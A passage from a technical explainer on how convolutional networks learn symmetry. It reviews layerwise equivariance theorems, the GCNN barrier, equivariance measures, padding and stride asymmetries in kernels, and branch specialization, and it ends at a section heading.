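3. Suppose a row of $A$ contained two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. Give the first of these two neurons the value $-b$ and the second the value $a$. On the left, the row adds up to $-ab + ab = 0$. On the right, rectification has already removed the negative value, so the row gives $ab$. The two sides differ, so each row can contain only one positive number.

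Mixtures of curve detectors can be equivariant without being copies of one another. But this result implies that if a network uses rectification and is equivariant in every layer, transforming the input can only reorder and rescale its neurons. The neurons that are reordered must therefore form families of transformed copies, which are pairs in the case of flips.

For some small networks, the symmetry of the layers follows from that of the output. Take a network $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ whose two weight matrices are square and invertible, and suppose that transforming the input by $\rho_0$ always transforms the output by $\rho_2$. Writing $y = W_1 x$ and multiplying both sides by $W_2^{-1}$ gives

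$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \rho_0 W_1^{-1} y) = W_2^{-1} \rho_2 W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$$

This is the equation above with $A = W_1 \rho_0 W_1^{-1}$ and $B = W_2^{-1}\rho_2 W_2$, so $A$ is a scaled permutation and both layers are equivariant. Bökman and Kahl prove a similar result for an invariant network with a single output. But the condition on the matrices is strong. It rules out the unused neuron in the counterexample, and real networks usually change the number of channels from layer to layer, so their weight matrices aren't square.

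### Deeper networks

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* extends the result to deeper networks through a different argument. If a network is invariant to flips, flipping the weights of its first layer gives a second set of weights that computes the same function, because it has the same effect as flipping the image. A network is identifiable if any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by a permitted change to the hidden neurons, such as reordering them. In an identifiable network, flipping the first layer's weights must therefore be equivalent to such a change, so the first layer is equivariant. The same argument applies to the later layers. Inactive neurons are an exception, so the theorem first sets their weights to zero.

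Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with certain activation functions, including tanh, a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. For deep networks with rectification it remains an open problem. One obstacle is the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

Two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a value on as if it had not been rectified, which makes mixtures of neurons possible again. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that add a block's input to its output, as ResNet does. It therefore can't yet guarantee the symmetry observed in InceptionV1 or ResNet50.

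The theorem's prediction was tested in small, four-layer fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the second half of training, the objective also rewarded each network for responding correctly to left-right flips of the images, but it didn't constrain individual layers. A linear map was then fitted to predict the activations for a flipped input from those for the original. For a classifier with tanh in the first layer, the median relative error was 0.077 for left-right flips and 0.48 for up-down flips, which training hadn't rewarded. Most of its first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed, as the theory allows for tanh.

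With GELU, a smooth function similar to rectification that satisfies the same identity, the error for left-right flips was 0.19 after the first layer but 0.064 after the next set of weights. This fits the theory, because bypassing the activation function takes two sets of weights. So in a network with rectification, a search for mirrored filters may miss some symmetry that the output has.

### From the permutation conjecture to GCNNs

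Bökman and Kahl argue that ordinary training produces symmetric layers. Their argument starts from the permutation conjecture, which Entezari and colleagues published in 2022. Reordering a network's channels, and adjusting the next layer to match, doesn't change what the network computes. The conjecture is that most networks with the same architecture and training data differ mainly in this order. If that's right, averaging the weights of two such networks, after a suitable reordering of one, should give a network that works about as well as either.

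The argument for left-right flips runs as follows:

1. Flip every kernel of a convolutional network. The new network treats a flipped image as the old one treats the original, apart from small discrepancies that stride can cause.
2. The initial weights are random, and a set of flipped kernels is as likely as the original set.
3. If the training data contains flipped images as often as the originals, a training run on the flipped sequence of images is also as likely as the original run.
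4. A trained network and its mirror image are therefore equally likely results of training.
5. By the permutation conjecture, some reordering of channels should align these two networks.
6. If the aligned weights are nearly equal, then $\tau(\psi) \approx P_1 \psi P_0^{\top}$ in every layer.
7. If each reordering also restores the original order when applied twice, this is the kernel constraint, and the network is close to a GCNN.

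The first four steps are fairly safe when researchers augment the training data with flipped copies of the photographs. The fifth depends on a conjecture that has experimental support but no proof. The sixth needs more than the conjecture provides, because two networks can have a good average even if their weights differ considerably. The seventh can fail when a layer has several similar filters. For example, filter 1's best match might be filter 2, filter 2's might be filter 3, and filter 3's might be filter 1, so two flips wouldn't return each filter to its place. Bökman and Kahl therefore present the conclusion as a conjecture of their own.

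### The GCNN barrier

To measure how close a network is to a GCNN, Bökman and Kahl merge it with its own mirror image. They copy the network, flip all the kernels of the copy, and reorder its channels so that their activations match those of the original as well as possible. They then average the two sets of weights and rescale the averaged channels, because averaging imperfect copies reduces the variation in their output. Let $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ be the test accuracies of the two networks and $\zeta_{\text{avg}}$ that of the average. The GCNN barrier is

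$$\frac{\tfrac12(\zeta_1 + \zeta_2) - \zeta_{\text{avg}}}{\tfrac12(\zeta_1 + \zeta_2)}$$

If applying the reordering twice restores the original order, the averaged kernels satisfy the kernel constraint exactly, because flipping them swaps the two halves of the average. The barrier is then the share of its accuracy that the network loses when a perfectly symmetric version replaces its weights.

The table shows results for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 18 to 24 networks of each kind. The invariance error measures how much a network's output changes when the image is flipped. The invariance loss is an extra penalty on such changes during training.

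| Training of VGG11 | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.050 |
| Flipped images | 90.1% | 0.282 | 0.040 |
| Flipped images, invariance loss after the first fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.126 | 0.013 |
| Flipped images, invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.0019 |
| Flipped images, symmetry built in | 89.9% | Almost 0 | 0.0009 |

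Networks trained with the invariance loss were almost as symmetric inside as those with built-in symmetry. This is strong evidence that learned invariance usually comes with layerwise equivariance, at least for flips. When Bökman and Kahl merged two separately trained networks that both used the invariance loss, the barrier was 0.037, about twenty times as high as when they merged one such network with its mirror image.

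The evidence that ordinary training leads to the same structure is weaker. For VGG11 networks trained with flipped images, the barrier between a network and its own mirror image was 0.040, not much below the 0.051 between two separate networks. Without flipped images, the barrier between a network and its mirror image was 0.050, practically the same as between two unrelated networks.

ResNet50 on ImageNet gives clearer results. Merging it with its mirror image lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for one standard training recipe and 2.9 for an older one. Bökman and Kahl compare these drops with the 20-point loss other researchers had reported for merging two separately trained ResNet50s. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the gap is large. Training with an invariance loss reduced the barrier to 0.0054.

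Self-supervised versions of ResNet50, which learn from photographs without labels, don't fit this pattern. Their barriers ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.038 and 0.055 for the two supervised recipes. This is surprising because they are trained to give similar responses to altered versions of a photograph, including flipped ones, and three of the four had lower invariance errors than either supervised network. Bökman and Kahl report the discrepancy without explaining it. The self-supervised networks may become invariant through layers that aren't equivariant, or the matching method may fail to find the right pairs.

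The matching method sometimes fails even on GCNNs, where the correct pairs are known, mainly because layers contain many filters that are almost zero. A high barrier can therefore mean that the method missed a symmetry. Bökman and Kahl also trained ResNet50 on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224, which removes a mismatch due to stride. The invariance error fell from 0.228 to 0.162, but the barrier rose from 0.038 to 0.056, and this result is unexplained. All these tests concern left-right flips, so they provide no direct evidence about the rotated and recoloured families of early vision. The conjecture also doesn't specify how low a barrier has to be for a network to count as close to a GCNN.

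### A contrary finding

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) concluded, by contrast, that ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated images don't learn layerwise equivariance and that their invariance arises in the final layers. The researchers trained ten ordinary networks on handwritten digits in random orientations, and ten group convolutional neural networks (GCNNs) that were equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Both types exceeded 98% accuracy. The researchers measured equivariance inside a network by comparing each channel's map for a rotated image with a rotated copy of that channel's map for the original image. The ordinary networks scored much worse than the GCNNs. Their scores changed slightly at the start of training and did not improve after that.

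Like the measure that Farzmahdi and colleagues applied to AlexNet, this test compares each channel only with itself, so it can't detect a family of copied neurons. In the two-filter example, A and B both fail it completely, although the pair is perfectly equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues accounted for the built-in reordering of channels in the GCNNs, but assumed that each channel stays in place in the ordinary networks. They acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to this simple form of equivariance.

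They also searched separately for copied filters, and this result is harder to dismiss. In AlexNets trained on digits, they took random kernels and looked for the closest match in any other filter of the same layer, allowing quarter turns. In a GCNN, the distance to the best match is zero. In ordinary AlexNets it was above zero, and training with rotated digits did not reduce it. So these networks did not learn exact rotated copies.

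Kvinge and colleagues call this search preliminary and say that it doesn't disprove learned reordering. It covered one architecture and averaged over all its convolutional layers, so it could have missed a few symmetric families in an early layer. Digits are also much simpler than photographs, and a network may be able to classify them without precise families. Most likely, learned symmetry depends on the data, the transformation and the layer, and training on transformed images does not guarantee it.

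### Whether built-in symmetry pays at scale

If networks learn symmetry anyway, designers might gain little by building it in. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2, and other scientific models have since relied on data augmentation too. Their developers found that augmentation performs about as well, is simpler to implement and takes less computation. Most of these models are transformers, which lack convolution's fixed local kernels.

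Controlled comparisons are more favourable to built-in symmetry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Both were trained to predict how solid objects move and collide, a task in which rotating the whole scene rotates the answer. Even with practically unlimited data, the equivariant model had about half the error of the standard one at every amount of training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Its advantage was larger with limited data, but augmentation let the standard model catch up if it trained on the same examples thousands of times.

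Comparing models by their number of operations may favor the equivariant model, because its many small operations run less efficiently on current hardware. Brehmer and colleagues report that models with equal counts could differ tenfold in training time. Their largest compute budget was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studied networks that predict the forces between atoms and found that equivariance matters more as models grow.

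*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that, in all but the smallest cases, small two-layer networks trained with augmentation failed to reach a target that an invariant network reached. Averaging the trained network's outputs over all transformed versions of each input made it match the invariant network. However, the invariant network's symmetry was imposed only at the output, so the result doesn't carry over to GCNNs, which are symmetric in every layer.

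For photographs, built-in symmetry can now reduce the cost of computation. Older symmetric networks saved parameters, but they used each parameter in more calculations and so trained slowly. Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, avoid this by changing how the network represents a mirrored pair. If $a$ and $b$ are the values of two neurons that a flip exchanges, they use

$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

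A flip leaves $s$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $d$. An equivariant layer can't have a weight from $d$ to an output that should stay unchanged, because the flip would then change that output. It also can't have a weight from $s$ to an output that should reverse sign. Half of the weight matrix is therefore zero, and the layer needs half as many multiplications. The network converts $s$ and $d$ back to $a$ and $b$ before each activation function, because the function preserves equivariance only when applied to neurons that swap under a flip.

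On ImageNet, these networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ones as their size grew, with half the computation per image. Bökman and colleagues conclude that learned equivariance is a reason to build equivariance in, although others had used it as an argument against doing so, because if the network will become symmetric anyway, building in the symmetry reduces computation. They caution that their design has equal numbers of $s$ and $d$ values, whereas ordinary networks trained to classify images often learn more features that a flip leaves unchanged.

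*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns. Its equivariant layers need 5.33 times less computation than ordinary ones. A large vision transformer built from them matched the accuracy of the ordinary version with about 40% less computation overall. A variant in which only the earlier layers were equivariant did equally well.

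The disagreement is partly about which savings to count, since augmentation saves engineering time and built-in symmetry saves data or arithmetic. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers' time is often the main constraint in industry and calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

### How GCNNs lose their built-in symmetry

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) showed in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* that GCNNs can learn to break the equivariance built into their architecture when a layer with a stride greater than 1 samples different positions after a rotation. They trained a small GCNN to tell an image from the same image rotated by 90 degrees, which should be impossible for a rotation-invariant network. It succeeded perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide but failed when the image was 33 pixels wide, a width at which the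 sampled positions coincide.

Networks also exploit this loophole without being explicitly trained to. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with built-in equivariance to quarter turns to classify ImageNet and measured its equivariance error at several depths. Training reduced the error in most of the network but increased it in the last stage. This is consistent with InceptionV1, where families of rotated features become less prominent after the early layers.

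For networks trained on upright images, losing symmetry raises test accuracy on upright images and lowers it on rotated ones, as the table shows. The exact GCNN differs from the approximate one only in its input size, which prevents the loss of symmetry.

| Dataset and test images | Ordinary network | Approximate GCNN | Exact GCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, upright | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all four quarter turns | 52.7% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
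| ImageNet, upright | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, all four quarter turns | 48.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the approximate network gained 1.4 points on upright images by giving up part of its symmetry. Photographs are usually upright, so orientation carries information that an exactly invariant network discards. But the final layers also became less equivariant on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue that should have no preferred orientation. Edixhoven and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that the network may have learned an unknown bias in the images.

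## How data, padding and downsampling affect learned symmetry

A network's learned symmetry may come from its training photographs or from augmentation. The arithmetic of the layers can also affect symmetry by making the weights lopsided. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a measure of symmetry and experiments that change one cause at a time. The GCNN barrier is one such measure, but Bökman and Kahl used it only for flips. Other measures use a layer's activations or the average of its weights, and their results sometimes differ because they measure different things.

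### Undoing a transformation with a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi applied their definition of equivariance to AlexNet. After one of the convolutions, they inserted a layer that moved each value to its transformed position and then mixed the channels with learned filters. They trained only this layer, on transformed photographs, to restore the correct classifications. If the features are equivariant, the error rate should return to AlexNet's usual 43%.

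| Position of the extra layer | Left-right flip | Up-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra layer | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| After convolution 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| After convolution 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| After convolution 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

The early layers retained almost everything needed to undo an up-down flip or a quarter turn, and the later layers retained somewhat less. Left-right flips needed no correction because the network's answers were already nearly invariant to them. The proportion of channels that were approximately invariant to left-right flips rose from 54% in the first layer to almost 100% in the fifth, while the proportion for quarter turns fell from 44% to 22%.

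This test accepts any linear map, so a layer can pass even if none of its neurons are copies of each other. The first layer may pass without training. Lenc and Vedaldi took its values before rectification, when each is still a weighted sum of pixels, so random kernels would also pass if there were enough of them to reconstruct every patch.

### Finding each channel's best partner

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, designed a measure that looks for copied neurons. For channel $c$ and transformation $g$, it is

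$$E(c,g)=\max_{c'}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(T_g x)_c,\ T_g f(x)_{c'}\big)$$

For each channel $c$, the program compares the channel's map for the transformed image with the transformed versions of all channels' original maps, and finds the most similar one. The layer's score is the average of these highest similarities over channels and images. For a separate invariance score, the program compares each channel only with itself.

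The mirrored filters A and B pass this test, though they fail when each channel is compared only with itself. B's map for the flipped row is 1 1 0, which is A's map for the original row, 0 1 1, reversed.

Bruintjes and colleagues use correlation because cosine similarity increases when both maps have a high average. For example, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 1 to every value gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The correlation is −1 in both cases because the patterns are still opposites.

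With this measure, a channel may have a good match by chance, especially in a wide layer, and several channels may share one match, in which case no reordering exists. The measure also misses features that are mixtures of neurons, and it works only for transformations that map the grid onto itself, such as quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts.

### Very small shifts and aliasing

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the effect of an extremely small transformation. Let $g_t$ be a shift or rotation by an amount $t$. The Lie derivative of a network $f$ is

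$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\,(T'_{g_t})^{-1} f(T_{g_t}x)$$

The measure is computed by transforming the image slightly, computing the output, reversing the transformation on the output and recording how fast the result changes with $t$. A perfectly equivariant network gives 0. A classifier's scores have no position, so for them the measure is their sensitivity to the transformation.

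The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule of calculus, so it can be split between layers. For a layer $h$ followed by a layer $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x)$$

Each layer adds its own error, which later layers enlarge or shrink (the factor $df$). Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error in convolutional networks arises in downsampling and in activation functions such as rectification. They attribute it to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. For example, keeping every second value of the row 0 1 0 1 0 1 gives 0 0 0, but if the row first shifts by one place, the result is 1 1 1, so fine stripes become a flat area whose brightness depends on the shift. Rectification also causes aliasing because cutting off negative values creates sharp corners, which contain finer detail than the grid can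 hold.

When Gruver and colleagues apply the measure inside a network, they assume that a transformation moves values across the map but not between channels. A family of rotated curve detectors would therefore count as an error. Their results are easier to interpret for a network's final scores than for its hidden layers.

### Two measures from 2026

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately. The equivariance score measures how well linear combinations of positions in the original maps correlate with combinations of positions in the transformed maps. A high correlation means spatial information survives, even if it has moved. The invariance score also requires the combinations themselves to match. However, the method pairs each channel with itself, so it also misses copied neurons.

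Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, demonstrated this fault. SEIS recognised a rotation of the grid but treated a legitimate exchange of channels as a loss of information. They propose comparing similarities between images instead. For a set of images, let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of activation lists, and $K'$ the same table for the transformed images. After centring both tables, they compute

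$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|}$$

This quantity is called centred kernel alignment. Reordering neurons does not change how similar two activation lists are, so a layer made of complete families scores 1, and researchers can compute the score without knowing which neuron replaces which. A score below 1 rules out equivariance in which the transformation only reorders, rotates or reflects the activation lists, but a score of 1 does not prove equivariance.

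Schlesinger and colleagues also tested the measures on networks that process sets of points. A version of Gruver and colleagues' error, scaled by the size of the output, gave an untrained network a lower error (0.25) than a provably equivariant one (1.00). The untrained network's output hardly responded to its input, so rotation hardly changed it. CKA ranked the networks correctly, but it is a poor tool for studying aliasing because it stayed at 0.999 when subsampling a feature map raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217.

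### Changing the data and the augmentation

Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of a dataset of the digits 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The first had upright digits, the second had digits randomly placed in one of four orientations with the usual labels, and the third had rotated digits with labels that also included the orientation, so the network had to distinguish orientations. Rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers was practically the same in all three, and differences appeared only near the output. In those early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, as expected if different channels detect rotated versions of the same feature.

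Augmentation has a clearer effect on deeper layers. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Bruintjes and colleagues found that random cropping, which shifts the image, increased translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Flips did not, and neither did CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another. Lin, Farrahi and Cai used SEIS to compare ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of size. Augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest, so a layer can become more invariant without losing information about position.

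Schlesinger and colleagues repeated the comparison on six tasks, including image recognition and the prediction of fluid flow, with ten training runs for each network and dataset. Training on rotated examples raised CKA in the last layer for most tasks but not for colouring grey photographs. They suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position.

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the training and kept the architecture fixed, so the results are good evidence that augmentation causes some learned symmetry. But the gains are mostly in middle and late layers, whereas InceptionV1's rotated families are mostly in early ones, so augmentation probably doesn't explain those families.

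### Capacity, and transformers compared with convolutional networks

Gruver and colleagues measured 410 published image classifiers and found that more accurate ones were generally less sensitive to small shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly less sensitive to shifts than vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them. Many trained transformers were more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks, even though only convolution has weight sharing designed for shifts.

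Bruintjes and colleagues compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design, and found more translation equivariance in the convolutional networks' early and middle layers. This seems to contradict Gruver and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Gruver and colleagues compared final scores under very small shifts, which expose aliasing, while Bruintjes and colleagues looked at hidden layers and moved images by 1 to 32 whole pixels. Convolutional networks can preserve shifts well in their early layers and still lose their advantage by the output.

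The SEIS scores fit this reading. ResNet101's equivariance score fell from 0.94 in the first layers to 0.51 at the end, while a vision transformer's began at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and ended at 0.47. These scores come from small shifts, rotations and changes of size applied together, so they don't measure equivariance to translation alone.

The effect of capacity also depends on the measure. When Bruintjes and colleagues made a network two, four or eight times as wide, its intermediate layers became less translation-equivariant. They suggest that a small network needs compact representations, which favour equivariance. Gruver and colleagues found the opposite trend in final scores, which were less sensitive to shifts in larger models of the same family. More training data and better training recipes also reduced this sensitivity, often more than an architectural change that blurs the maps before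 downsampling to reduce aliasing. However, most of these models were not trained to isolate one factor, and the improved recipes changed many things at once, so the comparisons are largely correlational.

Learned symmetry also weakens on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and even less so on medical images. This gap was about as large for transformers as for convolutional networks.

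### The symmetry of the mean kernel

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, measure weights instead of activations. They average a layer's kernels, across every input channel and neuron, into one small grid. In most layers of the image classifiers they examined, this mean kernel is nearly symmetric about its centre, although individual kernels are usually directional.

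To score a mean kernel $K$, they divide it by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) to get $\hat K$. Then they compare $\hat K$ with its transformed copies:

$$S(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{2\cdot 7}\sum_{T}\|T(\hat K)-\hat K\|$$

The sum covers the seven ways of turning or reflecting a square onto itself, apart from leaving it alone. These are three rotations, two flips and two reflections across the diagonals. A perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1. Now take a kernel whose only weight is at the middle of one side:

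```
0 1 0
0 0 0
0 0 0
```

A left-right flip leaves this kernel unchanged, so the distance is 0. Each of the other six transformations moves the 1 to another side. Two grids that each contain a single 1, in different places, are $\sqrt2$ apart, so

$$S = 1 - \frac{0 + 6\sqrt2}{14} \approx 0.39$$

Nine independent random weights also score about 0.4 on average. A score near 0.4 is therefore no evidence of partial symmetry.

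The score has a partial connection to equivariance. If a layer is equivariant to left-right flips, its kernels satisfy the kernel constraint. With $\tau$ for the flip, adding up all the kernels gives

$$\tau\Big(\sum_{a,b}K_{a\to b}\Big)=\sum_{a,b}K_{T(a)\to T(b)}=\sum_{a,b}K_{a\to b}$$

The last step holds because $T$ only reorders the neurons, so both sums contain the same kernels. A flip-equivariant layer must therefore have a flip-symmetric mean kernel.

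The converse is false. Suppose a layer has one input channel and two neurons, with these single-row kernels:

```
neuron 1       2   0   0
neuron 2      -1   2   1
mean         0.5   1  0.5
```

The mean is symmetric, but the layer does not contain 0 0 2, the mirror image of its first kernel. No combination of the two kernels produces it either, because any combination that ends in 2 has a 4 in the middle. A symmetric mean kernel therefore shows only that the layer's kernels don't favor one side on average, although a lopsided one would rule out exact equivariance.

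Trained kernels have directions that cancel when the kernels are averaged. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, split the 3×3 kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50 into simple patterns. The three main ones are a uniform grid, a left-to-right gradient and a top-to-bottom gradient. Together they account for 79% of the squared weights in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. When the researchers kept only these patterns and briefly retrained the networks, both reached at least 92% of their original accuracy. Gradients in opposite directions sum to zero, so a layer of directional kernels can have a symmetric mean.

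### How a stride of 2 makes the weights lopsided

Alsallakh and colleagues found much lower scores at certain layers of ResNet18, mainly those with a stride of 2. The cause is the way these layers use their padding. In the example below, a kernel of width 3 moves two steps at a time across a row with one zero added at each end:

```
width 6    0 a b c d e f 0      patches   0ab  bcd  def
width 7    0 a b c d e f g 0    patches   0ab  bcd  def  fg0
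```

With width 6, the kernel never reaches the zero on the right. The same happens vertically, so during training the kernel covers padding at the top and left of the map but never at the bottom or right, and its weights adapt to this imbalance.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Pad*, derive the condition for even padding. If a layer has kernel width $k$, stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, its input width must be

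$$w_{\text{in}} = s\,(w_{\text{out}}-1) + k - 2p$$

For each of ResNet's five downsampling layers, this reduces to $w_{\text{in}} = 2w_{\text{out}}-1$, so the input width must be odd every time. Working backwards from a final map of width $m$, the image must be $32(m-1)+1$ pixels wide. The usual 224 pixels violates the condition at every step, while 225 satisfies it throughout:

| Image | After each downsampling layer |
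|---|---|
| 224 | 112, 56, 28, 14, 7 |
| 225 | 113, 57, 29, 15, 8 |

To test the explanation, the researchers added one row and one column of constant pixels to the training images, choosing the sides at random, and retrained the networks. The mean kernels became much more symmetric. ImageNet accuracy also rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five networks they tried, including ResNet50, which went from 75.65% to 76.01%.

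Two further experiments in the 2020 version of *Mind the Pad* confirm that padding, not image size, causes the lopsided weights. With circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite side, ResNets trained at 224 pixels also developed symmetric mean kernels. VGG16 kept its symmetry at 225 pixels, although that size doesn't suit its downsampling layers. Those layers use max pooling without padding, so they have no weights to distort.

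The reason for the higher accuracy is less certain. Retraining ResNet18 and ResNet34 at 226 pixels brought no further gain, which Alsallakh and colleagues take as evidence that even padding, rather than image size, improves accuracy. But a 226-pixel image is 113 pixels wide after the first layer, the same as a 225-pixel one, so four of the five downsampling layers still have even padding. Both sizes also produce an 8×8 final map, compared with 7×7 for 224 pixels. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of even padding from that of a larger final map.

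### Remedies and their effect on predictions

Besides changing the image size, one can pad with mirrored values, which avoids the excess of zeros on two sides. Partial convolution treats positions outside the map as missing and rescales the sum of the remaining products. Blurring before downsampling also makes the mean kernels more symmetric. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues showed in *Mind the Pool* that networks can overfit to particular input sizes because of how downsampling layers divide the map, and proposed spatially balanced pooling to remove the cues that the networks exploit.

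These remedies matter most when the output depends on position. *Mind the Pad* describes a traffic-light detector that recognised a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the scene shifted slightly. Zero padding had produced bright and dark lines in the detector's feature maps, and one of these lines created a band-shaped blind spot, where a clearly visible light received a score of only 7%. Retraining with mirror padding raised average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 49.6% to 57.0% at the usual threshold for overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

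Alsallakh and colleagues compared two versions of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image. The published version uses ResNet50 and zero padding, and they retrained the other using partial convolution. Flip consistency is the percentage of pixels that keep their label when the image is flipped and the resulting labels are flipped back. Shift consistency is the same measure for shifts, ignoring the area that the shift leaves empty.

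| Network | Overlap with the correct regions | Flip consistency | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 60.5% | 91.42% | 95.42% |
| Partial convolution | 60.7% | 93.61% | 98.06% |

The proportion of pixels that changed label fell by about a quarter for flips and by more than half for shifts, while accuracy hardly changed. Both networks were trained with random flips and crops, so augmentation does not explain the difference. But partial convolution changes both how every layer treats the border and the weights the network learns, so the result supports better padding without showing that symmetric mean kernels caused the improvement. It also comes from a single pair of networks.

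### What remains to be explained

Uneven padding explains why some mean kernels are lopsided. The symmetry of the others must come from training, because VGG16 lacks it when its weights are still random. Alsallakh and colleagues found consistently high symmetry scores in classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365, and low scores in a VGG16 trained to count heads. They suggest that symmetry helps when turning an image leaves its label unchanged, as with most photographs of objects and scenes.

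Their own examples don't fit this explanation well. The head-counting network had low symmetry, even though turning a photograph doesn't change the number of heads in it. Rotation can change a house number, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, yet a VGG16 trained to read house numbers had high symmetry in all but a few layers. These networks also differed in more than their data, because the head-counting network was a published model with its own training procedure. The evidence that data affects the mean kernel is therefore only correlational.

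Augmentation can't be the whole explanation either. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that random left-right flips during training improved the symmetry, but they give no figures. Such flips favour only left-right symmetry, and the kernel with a single weight at the middle of its top side scores 0.39 despite having that symmetry. A score near 1 also requires symmetry between top and bottom and between rows and columns, which photographs of upright scenes do not obviously encourage. Capacity may also matter, because the researchers noticed that drastically shrinking a network reduced the symmetry.

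Retraining experiments have established the role of padding, but nobody has yet used them to separate the effect of the data from that of augmentation. One test would be to train VGG16 on upright and on randomly rotated photographs, each with and without flip augmentation, and compare the mean kernels.

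## Branch specialization and the evidence for it

Padding and stride affect what a layer's weights look like, and branches affect where in the layer each feature ends up. *Branch Specialization*, by Voss and colleagues, defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to parallel information, although later layers receive both that information and the branch's output. The four parallel paths in each InceptionV1 block are branches in this sense.

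In a layer without branches, the order of the neurons is arbitrary and random initial weights don't favour any order, so a given feature is equally likely to form at any neuron. In a branched layer, neurons can be reordered within a branch but generally not between branches, because different branches have different kernels or inputs. In branch specialization, features of one type cluster in one branch instead of being equally likely to form anywhere in the layer.

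The baseline can be made exact. Suppose a layer has $N$ neurons, of which $n$ belong to a certain branch, and $K$ neurons of the layer detect features of one type. If the features are placed at random, the branch should contain $Kn/N$ of them on average, and the probability that it contains all of them is

$$P = \frac{\binom{n}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}} = \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{n-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{n-K+1}{N-K+1}$$

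If a layer has eight neurons, two of them in a branch, and two of the eight detect colour, the probability that both colour detectors are in that branch by chance is 2/8 × 1/7, or 1 in 28.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, use a narrower definition. Their branches are complete sub-networks with identical architecture, and the network adds up their outputs:

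$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k(x)$$

The branches differ only in their random initial weights, so every branch could in principle take any role. InceptionV1 doesn't fit this definition, because its branches have different kernel sizes and each block stacks their outputs instead of adding them. Specialization also has a slightly different meaning here, since it refers to what a whole branch contributes to the answer rather than where individual features lie.

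### Residual blocks as branches

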